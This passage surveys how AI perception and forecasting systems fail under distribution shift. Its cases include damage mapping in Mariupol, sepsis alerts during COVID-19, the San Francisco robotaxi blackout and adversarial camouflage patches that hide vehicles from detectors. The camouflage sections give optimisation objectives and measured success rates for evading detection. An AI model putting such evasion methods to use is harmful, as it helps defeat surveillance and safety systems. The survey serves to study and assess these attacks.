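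The five best xView2 entries did very poorly on these buildings, with pixel-level F1 scores for destroyed buildings between 0.07 and 0.11. The fourth-placed entry had scored 0.82 on the ordinary xBD test. The substitute picture explains little of this drop. When it was paired with the real picture of the aftermath in Palu, the same entry's score for destroyed buildings fell only from 0.77 to 0.70.

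Spliced pictures might mislead a model in ways that real ones don't. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) examines 704 real cases from the xBD test set. Each is a damaged building with fewer than a quarter of its neighbours damaged. Nine models, including recent ones, detected 50% to 68% of these buildings. Guo and colleagues also ran seven of the models on the spliced pictures, where they detected only 1% to 6% of the damaged buildings. So the splicing test exaggerates how often models miss damaged buildings among mostly undamaged neighbours, but the models still missed about a third to a half of the real cases.

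Isolated damage could simply be harder to see. To find out, Guo and colleagues moved buildings into new surroundings without changing a pixel of the building itself, leaving floods out because there the surroundings are part of the definition:

- A damaged building that they moved among intact ones still counted as damaged only 11% to 23% of the time, depending on the model.
- An intact building among badly damaged ones counted as damaged 73% to 87% of the time.
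- When they removed the building and left an empty site among damaged neighbours, the models still reported damage there in 56% to 89% of cases.

The moved buildings were still recognisable. A network that saw only the building and a thin rim around it identified 90% of the moved damaged ones. But even that network missed 38% to 46% of the real isolated buildings that had been destroyed, so the surrounding street explains only part of the errors. Isolated damage is also rare in the training data, and it may look different from the wide fields of debris that a tsunami leaves.

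The models do worse when the destruction is more scattered. Outside floods, 10% of the damaged buildings in the xBD dataset stand among mostly intact ones, compared with 43% in İslahiye, a Turkish town that the 2023 earthquakes hit. Guo and colleagues ran three of the models on the whole town, which none of them had trained on. One found 1% of the destroyed buildings, and the other two found 31% and 32%. On the snowy outskirts, the models also mistook intact buildings for damaged ones. One flagged 11 of 38 intact buildings, apparently because snow had changed the ground around them.

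Melamed and colleagues thought that training on spliced pictures helps. They collected 45 real isolated buildings with damage, on which the fourth-placed entry scored zero. Further training on spliced pictures raised its F1 to 0.51 for major damage and 0.19 for destroyed buildings. Guo and colleagues tried the same idea on the much larger xBD test set with a different network. That network mostly learned to spot splices, detecting 88% of the spliced buildings but doing no better overall at real buildings that differ from their neighbours. It found slightly more of the isolated damage but also raised more false alarms about isolated intact buildings.

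To reduce this error, Guo and colleagues add two small networks to an existing model and multiply the probabilities from all three. One small network receives only the building as input, and the other is trained on images in which the building's surroundings are often swapped for those of another building. With this addition, the three models classified 27–44% of the moved intact buildings as damaged, down from 73–87%. In İslahiye, they then found 32–42% of the destroyed buildings. Guo and colleagues have not yet tested the method on war damage, which they expect to be mostly isolated.

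### From natural disasters to Mariupol

Shells and missiles damage buildings differently from wind or water. A storm strips roofs along its track, and a flood leaves roofs alone but surrounds houses with water that is easy to see from above. A shell may go through one roof and leave the house next door untouched. In an image with half-metre pixels, a hole one metre across covers about four pixels, and a blast that blows in the front of a building may not show from above at all. War damage also builds up over months, while most natural disasters are over in days.

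In *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones*, Risso, Goffi and colleagues (2024) tested whether disaster-response models work on a war absent from their training data. They used one satellite image of Mariupol from July 2021 and one from August 2022, after the Russian siege, and focused on the 16 square kilometres with the worst damage. The labels for 2,405 of the 6,310 buildings came from existing United Nations assessments, and civil engineering experts graded the rest.

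Risso and colleagues then ran the four networks from the winning xView2 entry on Mariupol without changes. These networks had trained only on the natural disasters in xBD. For comparison, they also tested the same networks after *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of new data. They fine-tuned the networks on three quarters of the area and tested them on the remaining quarter, repeating this for each quarter. They supplied the building outlines from a public map, so the networks didn't have to find the buildings.

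The table gives F1 scores in percent, first zero-shot and then after fine-tuning. "Two classes" means damaged or undamaged. "Three classes" separates moderate damage from severe damage and destruction, and the last column covers only the moderate class.

| Network | Two classes | Three classes | Moderate damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 56 → 66 | 38 → 59 | 31 → 72 |
| SEResNeXt | 60 → 69 | 47 → 46 | 42 → 70 |
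| SENet | 57 → 54 | 43 → 42 | 42 → 67 |
| DualPathNet | 56 → 59 | 39 → 55 | 32 → 72 |
| Average of all four networks' predictions | 65 → 67 | 44 → 58 | 35 → 73 |

Risso and colleagues treat 50% as the score for random guessing with two classes and 33% with three. By that standard, the single networks transferred only a little. Their balanced accuracy with two classes was 81% to 84%, and a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that they had transferred well.

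The networks failed most clearly on moderate damage. Risso and colleagues explain that war damage looks different from disaster damage, while an undamaged building looks the same in any setting. That is plausible, but the networks had also learned xBD's definitions of minor and major damage, and the Mariupol labels followed another scale. This mismatch may have contributed to the failure, and some of the improvement after fine-tuning may come from learning the new scale.

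Training on natural disasters first helped little once there was data from the war. A ResNet trained only on Mariupol scored 65% with two classes and 56% with three. Training it on xBD, the natural-disaster dataset, before Mariupol raised those scores by one point and three points, respectively.

Even the best result, 69%, probably overstates how well the networks would do in other cities. Each network was tested on a different quarter of Mariupol from the one in its training data, but in the same pair of pictures, with the same light and the same kinds of apartment block. Benson and Ecker found the same weakness, on a larger scale, in the xBD test.

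Gapp and colleagues labelled 5,075 buildings in six parts of Ukraine, including Mariupol, Bakhmut and Sievierodonetsk, and used them to fine-tune a model trained on xBD and artificial images. Fine-tuning improved the F1 score for grading damage by up to 40% in cities left out of the fine-tuning data, so images of the war in one city do help a model grade damage in another. They also cite a study that mapped damage in Gaza from a series of detailed satellite images, but note that such work leaves open how well the methods carry over between cities.

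### Following the same places over time

Detailed pictures of war zones are expensive, and a single pair can't show when the damage happened. *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine* (Dietrich, Peters and colleagues, 2024) instead uses free radar images from the European satellite Sentinel-1. Each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres, which is too coarse to show a hole in a roof, but the satellite passes over at least every 12 days or so.

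Their method compares each place with its own past. For every pixel, it takes the radar echoes from a reference year before the invasion and from a later three-month period, and reduces each series to seven statistics, such as the average, the highest value and the spread. The radar records two kinds of echo, so this gives 28 numbers per pixel. A random forest, which here averages the outputs of 50 simple decision trees, turns them into a probability of damage. Because the model assesses each pixel separately, it can't infer damage at one spot from the state of the street around it.

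Dietrich and colleagues trained their model on United Nations assessments of destroyed and severely damaged buildings in four areas, including Mariupol. They used the same places before the invasion as undamaged examples. In 14 other areas of Ukraine, the model reached an F1 score of 74.9% for damaged places. It found 84.6% of them, and 67.1% of the places it flagged as damaged were correct. With a stricter threshold, 90% of the flagged places were correct, but the model found only 46.5% of the damaged ones.

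These scores don't prove that radar is better than the detailed images of Mariupol. Dietrich and colleagues left out lighter damage, on which the Mariupol networks performed worst. Their model was also trained on one part of the war and tested on others, so it didn't have to transfer from peacetime to wartime data.

The 90% figure also depends on how common damage is, so it changes under label shift, as with the military trucks in the first section. About a third of the test examples were damaged. In a district where only 5% of places are damaged, fewer than half of the model's alarms would be correct. The published map of Ukraine reduces the problem by averaging over each building's outline and leaving out buildings that already looked damaged before the invasion. It shows more than 400,000 buildings, about 2.7% of the country's larger ones, as probably damaged.

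Dietrich and colleagues recommend the map for seeing where destruction is spreading and deciding where to send analysts, but state that it can't confirm damage to an individual building. It shows changes in farmland as damage unless someone masks out the fields, and it misses small buildings. They have tested it only in Ukraine and expect to need local data to fine-tune it elsewhere. Labelled damage data is plentiful for Ukraine and Gaza but almost nonexistent for wars that get little attention, where an automatic map would help most.

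### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Damage maps are made after a disaster, but forecasting models have to predict an unfamiliar disaster before it happens, and the most dangerous disasters may be stronger than any on record. Conventional weather forecasting models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, which apply to a record storm as much as to a weak one, whereas AI weather models learn from decades of past weather.

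In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI weather model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained several versions of the model, FourCastNet, on global weather from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all of the data, and another on data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. They then tested how well both versions forecast Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

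The version trained without strong cyclones predicted that the Category 5 storms would be much too weak. Its training data included plenty of weaker cyclones, but it couldn't extrapolate from them. Its accuracy on global weather as a whole was about the same as that of the version trained on all the data, so the usual overall score did not reveal this failure.

Other versions were trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They still had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that region, apparently because they had learned about strong cyclones elsewhere. The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme weather, but the researchers changed only which storms were in the training data, so they could tell that a new location was a much smaller obstacle for the model than a new intensity. The tests on buildings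 could not separate causes this way. In Mariupol, the place, the sensor, the type of damage and the grading scale all changed at once.

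## What happens when people and infrastructure stop behaving normally?

A damage-mapping model fails on Mariupol partly because the city no longer looks like anything in its training data. In the civilian crises below, the inputs looked familiar, but people behaved differently and some services had stopped working. Fever readings looked the same as before, and self-driving cars could recognise a traffic light without power. These crises left better public records than most wars do, so it is easier to see what went wrong and who noticed.

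### Shops, fraud checks and forecasts in spring 2020

In mid-April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the ten most popular search terms on Amazon were almost all for masks, toilet paper and disinfectant. Heaven's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* describes how such goods pushed phone cases, chargers and Lego out of the site's top ten within days. Nothing in demand data from earlier Aprils would have led a model to predict this. It was concept shift, because the same product in the same week of the year now needed a different forecast.

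Concept shift also affected fraud detection. A surge in spending on power tools or gardening supplies used to set off an alert, but under lockdown it usually meant that people were stuck at home. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training* reports that Featurespace, which supplies fraud detection to banks and insurers, revised its models to allow for this. As with the families fleeing at night in the first section, innocent behaviour had come to look suspicious.

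Companies could notice these failures fairly quickly. A shop finds out from its own sales whether a forecast was right, and a bank hears from customers whose cards it has wrongly blocked. Forecasters of the epidemic had a harder time. *Why robustness is key to deploying AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that government measures kept changing both how many people fell ill and the data about them, because the measures also affected how many tests were available and who got them. Most of the forecasts that worked were for only five days ahead.

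### The sepsis alert that Michigan switched off

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic Systems to spot it early. The model scores each patient and alerts staff when the score is high. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

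In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is an example of concept shift. A fever that once pointed to a bacterial infection might now be due to the virus. A co-author chaired the hospital committee that switched the model off, so this is an inside account.

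Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the nurses were right about the volume of alerts. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the 24 hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, with alerts for 9% of patients. Three weeks after, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, but alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363 a day, with alerts for 21% of patients.

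Some of the increase would have happened even if the model had made no errors, because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average (covariate shift). But the cancellations can't explain the whole increase. Even if all 3,525 missing patients had been too healthy to set off an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen only to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day concerned newly admitted patients who really were sicker, or patients whom the model misjudged. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so their figures don't show how many alerts came from each group, and the diagnosis of concept shift rests on the judgement of Michigan's clinicians. Even correct alerts might not have helped much, since many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

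The nurses noticed the failure because the model flooded them with alerts. If the pandemic had made it miss cases instead, they would have had no extra alerts to complain about. Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to monitor such models continuously and make it easy for staff to report problems.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Emergencies also push people to build new models quickly from whatever data they can find. DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that classifiers meant to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays had learned to recognise the source hospital instead of the disease. Developers had often taken images of infected patients from one source and images of everyone else from another. Any mark that identified the source therefore also predicted whether the patient was infected, which made it a shortcut feature.

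The shortcut stopped working on X-rays from other hospitals. This was covariate shift, since changing hospitals alters how an image looks but not whether the patient is infected. It was much harder to notice than the problem with the sepsis alerts, because the models scored well on held-back images from the original sources. Researchers found the fault by testing the models elsewhere and by examining which parts of each image affected the answer. The pneumonia detector in the first section had the same problem before the pandemic, and Finlayson and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner and the technician.

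### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation left nearly a third of San Francisco without power, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the driverless taxi service, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Some stopped at dark signals and stayed there.

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each driver halts and then takes a turn, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car also sends a request to a human remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. The company adopted this check as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says that it worked in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Treating each one as a four-way stop was still right,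 but dark signals had become far more common. This kind of change is called label shift, and it is supposedly the easy kind to correct.

The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator with the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
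| 12:00 p.m. | First traffic lights go dark; Waymo's cars cope well for several hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| After 5:14 p.m. | A stopped Waymo car blocks an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
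| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis |

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. It points out that this total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the trouble at traffic lights that had lost power. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the local transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably confusing stops with cars.

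The city found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA thinks this is an undercount, because staff had more urgent things to do than file reports, but admits it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut.

### Why the human help ran out

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure". That is fair, but the software and its operation are hard to separate, because the software relied on people for help and there were only enough of them for an ordinary day.

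Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received or how many assistants it had on duty, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 800 cars are on the road, each has a 1% chance of requesting help in any given minute, and each request takes an assistant one minute to answer. That averages eight requests per minute. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in the same minute less than once every 10,000 minutes, so 20 assistants seem to be enough.

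A blackout gives all the cars a reason to ask at the same time. Suppose it raises each car's chance of asking from 1% to 4% per minute. That still sounds small, but 32 requests now arrive in the first minute and the assistants can answer only 20. The rest wait, and more join them. After half an hour, over 200 cars are standing still and the next one to ask will wait about ten minutes. (The queue grows a little more slowly as it lengthens, because a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again.)

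An average over the year would hide this. If a five-hour blackout happens once a year, it raises a car's average chance of asking for help from 1% to about 1.002%. A test that measures how often a single car needs help would therefore give almost the same result with or without blackouts. It wouldn't measure whether the cars need help at the same time, which is what matters here.

The real queue of requests for help may have made itself longer, because a car waiting at a junction blocks traffic, and the congestion creates new situations in which other cars need help. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggested, explicitly as speculation, that a poor system for sorting requests could make delays keep growing beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. He also considered that the cars might have lost wireless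 communication or rejected their assistants' advice. Waymo's later account supports the idea that requests piled up, but it doesn't show how well the company managed the queue.

The staffed hotline that emergency services call when they need a Waymo car moved also failed that evening. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The power cut increased the work of the remote assistants, the hotline and the dispatchers at once, so none of them could make up for the others.

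The city had seen the hotline fail before the blackout. SFMTA mentions a much smaller emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers had to call the hotline five times over four hours without getting an effective response.

Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there have the reason for the dark signals and send fewer requests. This addresses the problem in the example above, where each car treated its dark signal as an isolated case. The fix is specific to power cuts, though, and the next event that affects many cars at once may be something else.

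### What regulators did, and what happened next

At a hearing in January 2026, Waymo's representative told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi service, that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The company at first treated the number of stops as confidential, then released it three weeks later. At a city hearing in March it apologised but wouldn't give the ratio of remote staff to cars, the most useful figure for judging whether the backup could fail again.

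In April, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for all driverless cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists standards for remote staff and a 30-second limit for responding to calls from emergency services. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. An order to leave won't clear a street if the cars are stuck. During the blackout, the city twice sent messages telling companies to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew there.

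The California Public Utilities Commission approved a large expansion of Waymo's service in August. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff had asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions and found its answer responsive. San Diego's transit agency objected, citing the blackout, but staff ruled that the objection fell outside their review. Staff checked that Waymo's written plan was complete but didn't require the company to test it under load.

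A broadly similar failure had already occurred in China. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that about 80 to 100 cars stopped and that other vehicles ran into some of them from behind. It attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a safety rule that made each car stop where it was. That rule is sensible when one car loses contact, but much less so when it stops every robotaxi on a ring road. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road because neither the emergency button nor the car's phone brought help.

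The police called it a system failure and reported no injuries. According to FintecDaily, in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Baidu restarted part of the service in August, mainly in the suburbs, without having published a cause. The lost connection is therefore still the most likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed. A draft Chinese national standard would require driverless cars to manage safely on their own when communication or remote help fails.

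Waymo has had further trouble in San Francisco. On 4 July, dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, the company paused its service when several cars couldn't get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, it paused again before bad weather arrived, because of forecasts of severe storms and unusually high tides (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Pausing early keeps the cars out of the way, but only if someone predicts the emergency.

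### Which of these problems would recur in a war?

Systems would certainly fail at the same time, and repeatedly. Shelling cuts the power to a whole district, and jamming satellite navigation affects every drone in the area that relies on it. Armed forces also install the same model on many machines, so a scene that causes errors in one copy will tend to cause them in the rest. If a few officers check all the outputs, their workload will jump just when the outputs are least reliable. Changes in people's routines matter too, for example to software that uses phone locations to estimate how many civilians remain in a part of Gaza.

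An overloaded human backup could have worse consequences in a system that recommends targets. Waymo's cars waited when nobody answered, which blocked the streets but kept them from driving into a junction without confirmation. A targeting system can keep producing recommendations however long the queue gets, and officers who fall behind may start approving them with less checking. The events in San Francisco didn't test that, because the cars needed permission to move and couldn't hurry the people who gave it.

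Nobody was trying to deceive any of these systems, either. The traffic signals really were dark, so Waymo can label a region as blacked out and expect the label to be true. An enemy who knew that a label like that made vehicles less cautious would have a reason to fake the conditions for it. He could choose when to do so, and would have no reason to stop when the defenders were short of staff. Michigan could switch off its alerts and Waymo could take its cars off the road, but an army in the middle of an attack may have nothing to use instead.

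## How can an opponent make objects unlike the training data?

The power cut in San Francisco was an accident, but an army can deliberately create conditions unfamiliar to the other side's software by changing how its vehicles look, so that a detector trained on ordinary pictures misses them. Some of these disguises are designed by computer, while others need only a cardboard box. Researchers have tested the computer-designed ones in detail, but mostly in simulators and on toy cars.

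### Changing the picture instead of the model

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to make the loss small. An attacker with a copy of the model can leave those numbers alone and adjust the picture instead, to make the loss large:

maximise loss(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

Here x is the picture, y is its correct answer, δ is the change to the pixels, and ε is the limit on that change, set so small that a person doesn't notice it. The altered picture is an *adversarial example*, an input someone has changed to make a model give a wrong answer.

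Tiny changes to an image can be enough to change a model's answer because there are so many pixels. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by 0.05 or −0.05 and adds the results to get the lead of "tank" over "truck". For one picture the lead is 4, which the softmax formula turns into 98% confidence in "tank". The attacker shifts every pixel by 1% of the brightness range, always in the direction that reduces the lead. Each shift lowers the lead by only 0.0005, but together they lower it by 5, to −1, and the model answers "truck" with 73% confidence. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically change the lead by about 0.05. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes they behave roughly like this sum.

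An army can't normally edit the pixels in an enemy's camera, so it has to change the object itself. This is much harder because standard adversarial examples often stop working after a small change in angle or lighting (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 2017).

### Patterns that work from many views

Their solution was to search for a pattern that works on average over many views, a method they named *expectation over transformation*. For hiding a vehicle, the general objective is:

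minimise: average over views t of [highest detection score in t(P)] + a × (unprintable colours in P) + b × (roughness of P)

P is the pattern. Each t is one combination of angle, distance and lighting, and t(P) is the picture a camera would take of the patterned vehicle in that view. A detector proposes many boxes in a picture and scores how likely each one is to contain an object. The attacker lowers the highest score because one high-scoring box is enough to reveal the vehicle. The other terms penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a distant camera would blur. The numbers a and b set the weight of those penalties. A program can't average over every possible view, so it picks a few at random, adjusts the pattern slightly and repeats.

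Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern computed to make a classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and recognised the turtle twice. It reliably recognised a printed turtle without the pattern. A baseball patterned to be mistaken for an espresso was labelled as one in only 59 of 100 photographs. Fooling a classifier from a wider range of viewpoints generally requires a more visible pattern.

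In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) computed a bright sticker that anyone could print and place next to an object, with no attempt to hide the change. When they put the sticker on a table beside a banana, a classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They think this works because a classifier must choose one label per picture, so it learns to respond to the most striking item. In their tests, the sticker worked far better than a picture of a real toaster. It also worked on a phone app whose model they hadn't used in the design, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

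### Patches seen from the air

Camouflage nets are awkward for something as large as an aircraft. A Dutch-led team that included a defence ministry researcher proposed using patches to hide planes from detection software instead (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*). They argue that software will increasingly sift drone footage and show people only the images in which it detects something. If the software misses a plane, nobody will look at the image, so the patch doesn't have to deceive a human.

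Researchers pasted patches onto planes in aerial images and measured average precision, a score that reflects both misses and false alarms. As a control they used patches of random noise, since covering any part of a plane makes it harder to find. A patch covering 1% of the box around the plane lowered the score to 38%, compared with 94% for noise. A patch covering 4% lowered it to 6%, but noise of that size already lowered it to 52%. Patches beside the plane lowered the score much less (to 83%, compared with 99% for noise), as did small patches in duller colours. They tested the patches only digitally, not as prints on real aircraft.

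For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du and colleagues (2021) printed their patches and filmed three real cars from above. The patches lowered the detector's score for each car by 25% to 80%. The same white car, with a patch on its roof, had both the largest drop, in a shaded side street, and the smallest, in a sunny car park. The size of the drop matters because a detector reports a car only if the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 would still be detected after a 25% drop, to 0.68, but would be missed after an 80% drop, to 0.18.

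Simulation also failed to predict the better place for the patch. Strips on the ground around the car worked better than a roof patch in the digital test but worse on the real cars. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports the same reversal, but its range of physical results matches Du's side-street results to three decimal places, so it would be unwise to count it as independent confirmation.

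### Patterns that cover the whole vehicle

A flat patch is visible only from some directions, so other researchers cover the entire vehicle with a pattern. They need a renderer, a program that draws the patterned vehicle from any angle. *CAMOU*, an early example, trained a network to imitate a driving simulator and then used that network to search for a pattern.

Better renderers produce better patterns, and poor renderers made early claims less reliable. In *FCA* (2021), the share of pictures in which a detector correctly found the car fell from 92% to 32% in simulation and from 100% to 65% on a toy car. *ACTIVE* (2023) re-tested the FCA pattern in a more realistic simulator, measuring the average precision of a popular detector called YOLOv3. The detector scored 91% on a plain car, 77% on a car with the FCA pattern, 70% on one with random colours, 60% on one with ordinary camouflage and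 59% on one with the CAMOU pattern. FCA's renderer had left out reflections from the car's metal surface, and those reflections hid much of the pattern. In *CNCA* (2024), FCA also did only slightly better than a random pattern. Designers of rival patterns ran these re-tests, but the explanation about reflections is convincing.

For each newer pattern, the table gives average precision in percent, first on the plain vehicle and then on the patterned one. The designers computed all three patterns against YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. *RAUCA* (2024) describes a pattern designed for varied weather, and *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed with more realistic lighting.

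| Pattern | Test | YOLOv3 | A detector not used in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTIVE | Simulation | 91 → 20 | Mask R-CNN: 94 → 45 |
| ACTIVE | 1:10 model car | 91 → 9 | YOLOv7: 95 → 49 |
| RAUCA | Simulation | 70 → 30 | YOLOX: 90 → 61 |
| RAUCA | 1:12 model car | 77 → 20 | – |
| R-PGA | Simulation | 53 → 2 | DINO: 90 → 74 |
| R-PGA | 1:24 model car | 91 → 28 | – |

Patterns also work against detectors that their designers didn't use, but less well against some of them. R-PGA reduced the scores of five other conventional detectors to between 2% and 25% in simulation. DINO and GLIP, two larger pretrained models, scored 74% and 67% on the patterned car. Both scores are higher than YOLOv3's on the plain car, although Lou and colleagues write that their pattern compromises even these two models.

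They also explain that earlier patterns are brittle because a pattern that works well on average can still fail completely from a few angles, and a drone circling a vehicle will eventually reach one of them. Their program therefore searches for the views where the pattern works worst and concentrates on improving it there.

Scale-model results need caution because they vary widely between laboratories. An older pattern called DTA reduced YOLOv3's score to 34% in the RAUCA tests on model cars but only to 83% in the R-PGA tests. The cameras were also very close to the models. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), a follow-up to RAUCA, used photographs of 1:12 models taken from 5 and 10 centimetres away, equivalent to 60 centimetres and 1.2 metres from a real car. The R-PGA photographs correspond to distances of about 5 to 12 metres.

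Recent work covers a wider range of targets. *VFACamou* (2026) presents clothing meant to hide people from drones, while *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tries to make vehicle patterns that fool detectors and that people won't notice. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) computes one pattern against several detectors at once. Other attacks target vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them in words. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a method for computing car patterns that make a driving model produce wrong text.

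### What the attacker has to know

Most of these designers had a copy of the detector. An army would rarely have one, so it would have to train a substitute detector and hope that a pattern designed against it also fools the real one. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND measured how much less effective attacks are without full knowledge of the target, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They trained a small network that sorted pictures into ten classes with 73% accuracy, then attacked it by changing pixels digitally.

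| What the attacker has | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its design and its training data | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy helped the defender surprisingly little in this test. Even the least informed attacker brought accuracy close to 10%, the level expected from guessing. But the network was simple and the attack was digital, so printing, weather and distance could not affect the result.

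*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tests printable patches on the hulls of disguised uncrewed boats. When the designers had full access to the camera's detector, the patches made it miss 18% to 23% of the boats it would otherwise have found. For a different type of detector, which the designers had not used to make the patches, the miss rate was 5% to 8%, or two or three pictures. None of the patches made a detector label a hostile boat as harmless.

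*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that academic research on attacking models often ignores operational conditions, and that ordinary hacking is often more practical for attackers who can get into a computer network. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

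### Distance, light and dirt

Zhang and colleagues also tested printed patches outdoors. They attached them to a Jeep, drove it around a remote property and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had full knowledge of the three detectors, and the patches had cut detection to almost nothing in digital tests. On the real Jeep, the patches disrupted detection only up to about 100 feet. Above that, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, although the Jeep was still recognisable. They estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against a sensor 250 kilometres away.

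RAND's researchers conclude that using patches to fool detectors poses less risk to the US military than academic research implies, but Du and colleagues call such attacks a realistic threat. The two tests used different cameras, patches and detectors, so their results don't directly contradict each other. RAND's result is probably the better guide to high-altitude surveillance, but many small drones fly close to their targets, where a camera can easily resolve a pattern.

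One of RAND's arguments is weaker than it looks because it depends on each video frame being an independent chance to detect the vehicle. RAND calculates that even if a pattern worked in 99% of frames, the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. But neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next. The detections would come in bunches when the view changed, with longer gaps between them.

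Poor visibility weakens some patterns much more than others. RAUCA still worked on model cars at night (14%, against 73% for the plain car) and in artificial fog (20%, against 72%). In the R-PGA experiments, YOLOv3 scored 23% against a pattern called GCAC in normal light but 82% in low light. Against R-PGA itself, its score rose from 18% to 36%. Designing patterns with simulated bad weather doesn't always help. Du and colleagues found that it made their roof patches less effective, even in simulated weather. Bad conditions can also hinder the defender. In the boat test, glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points.

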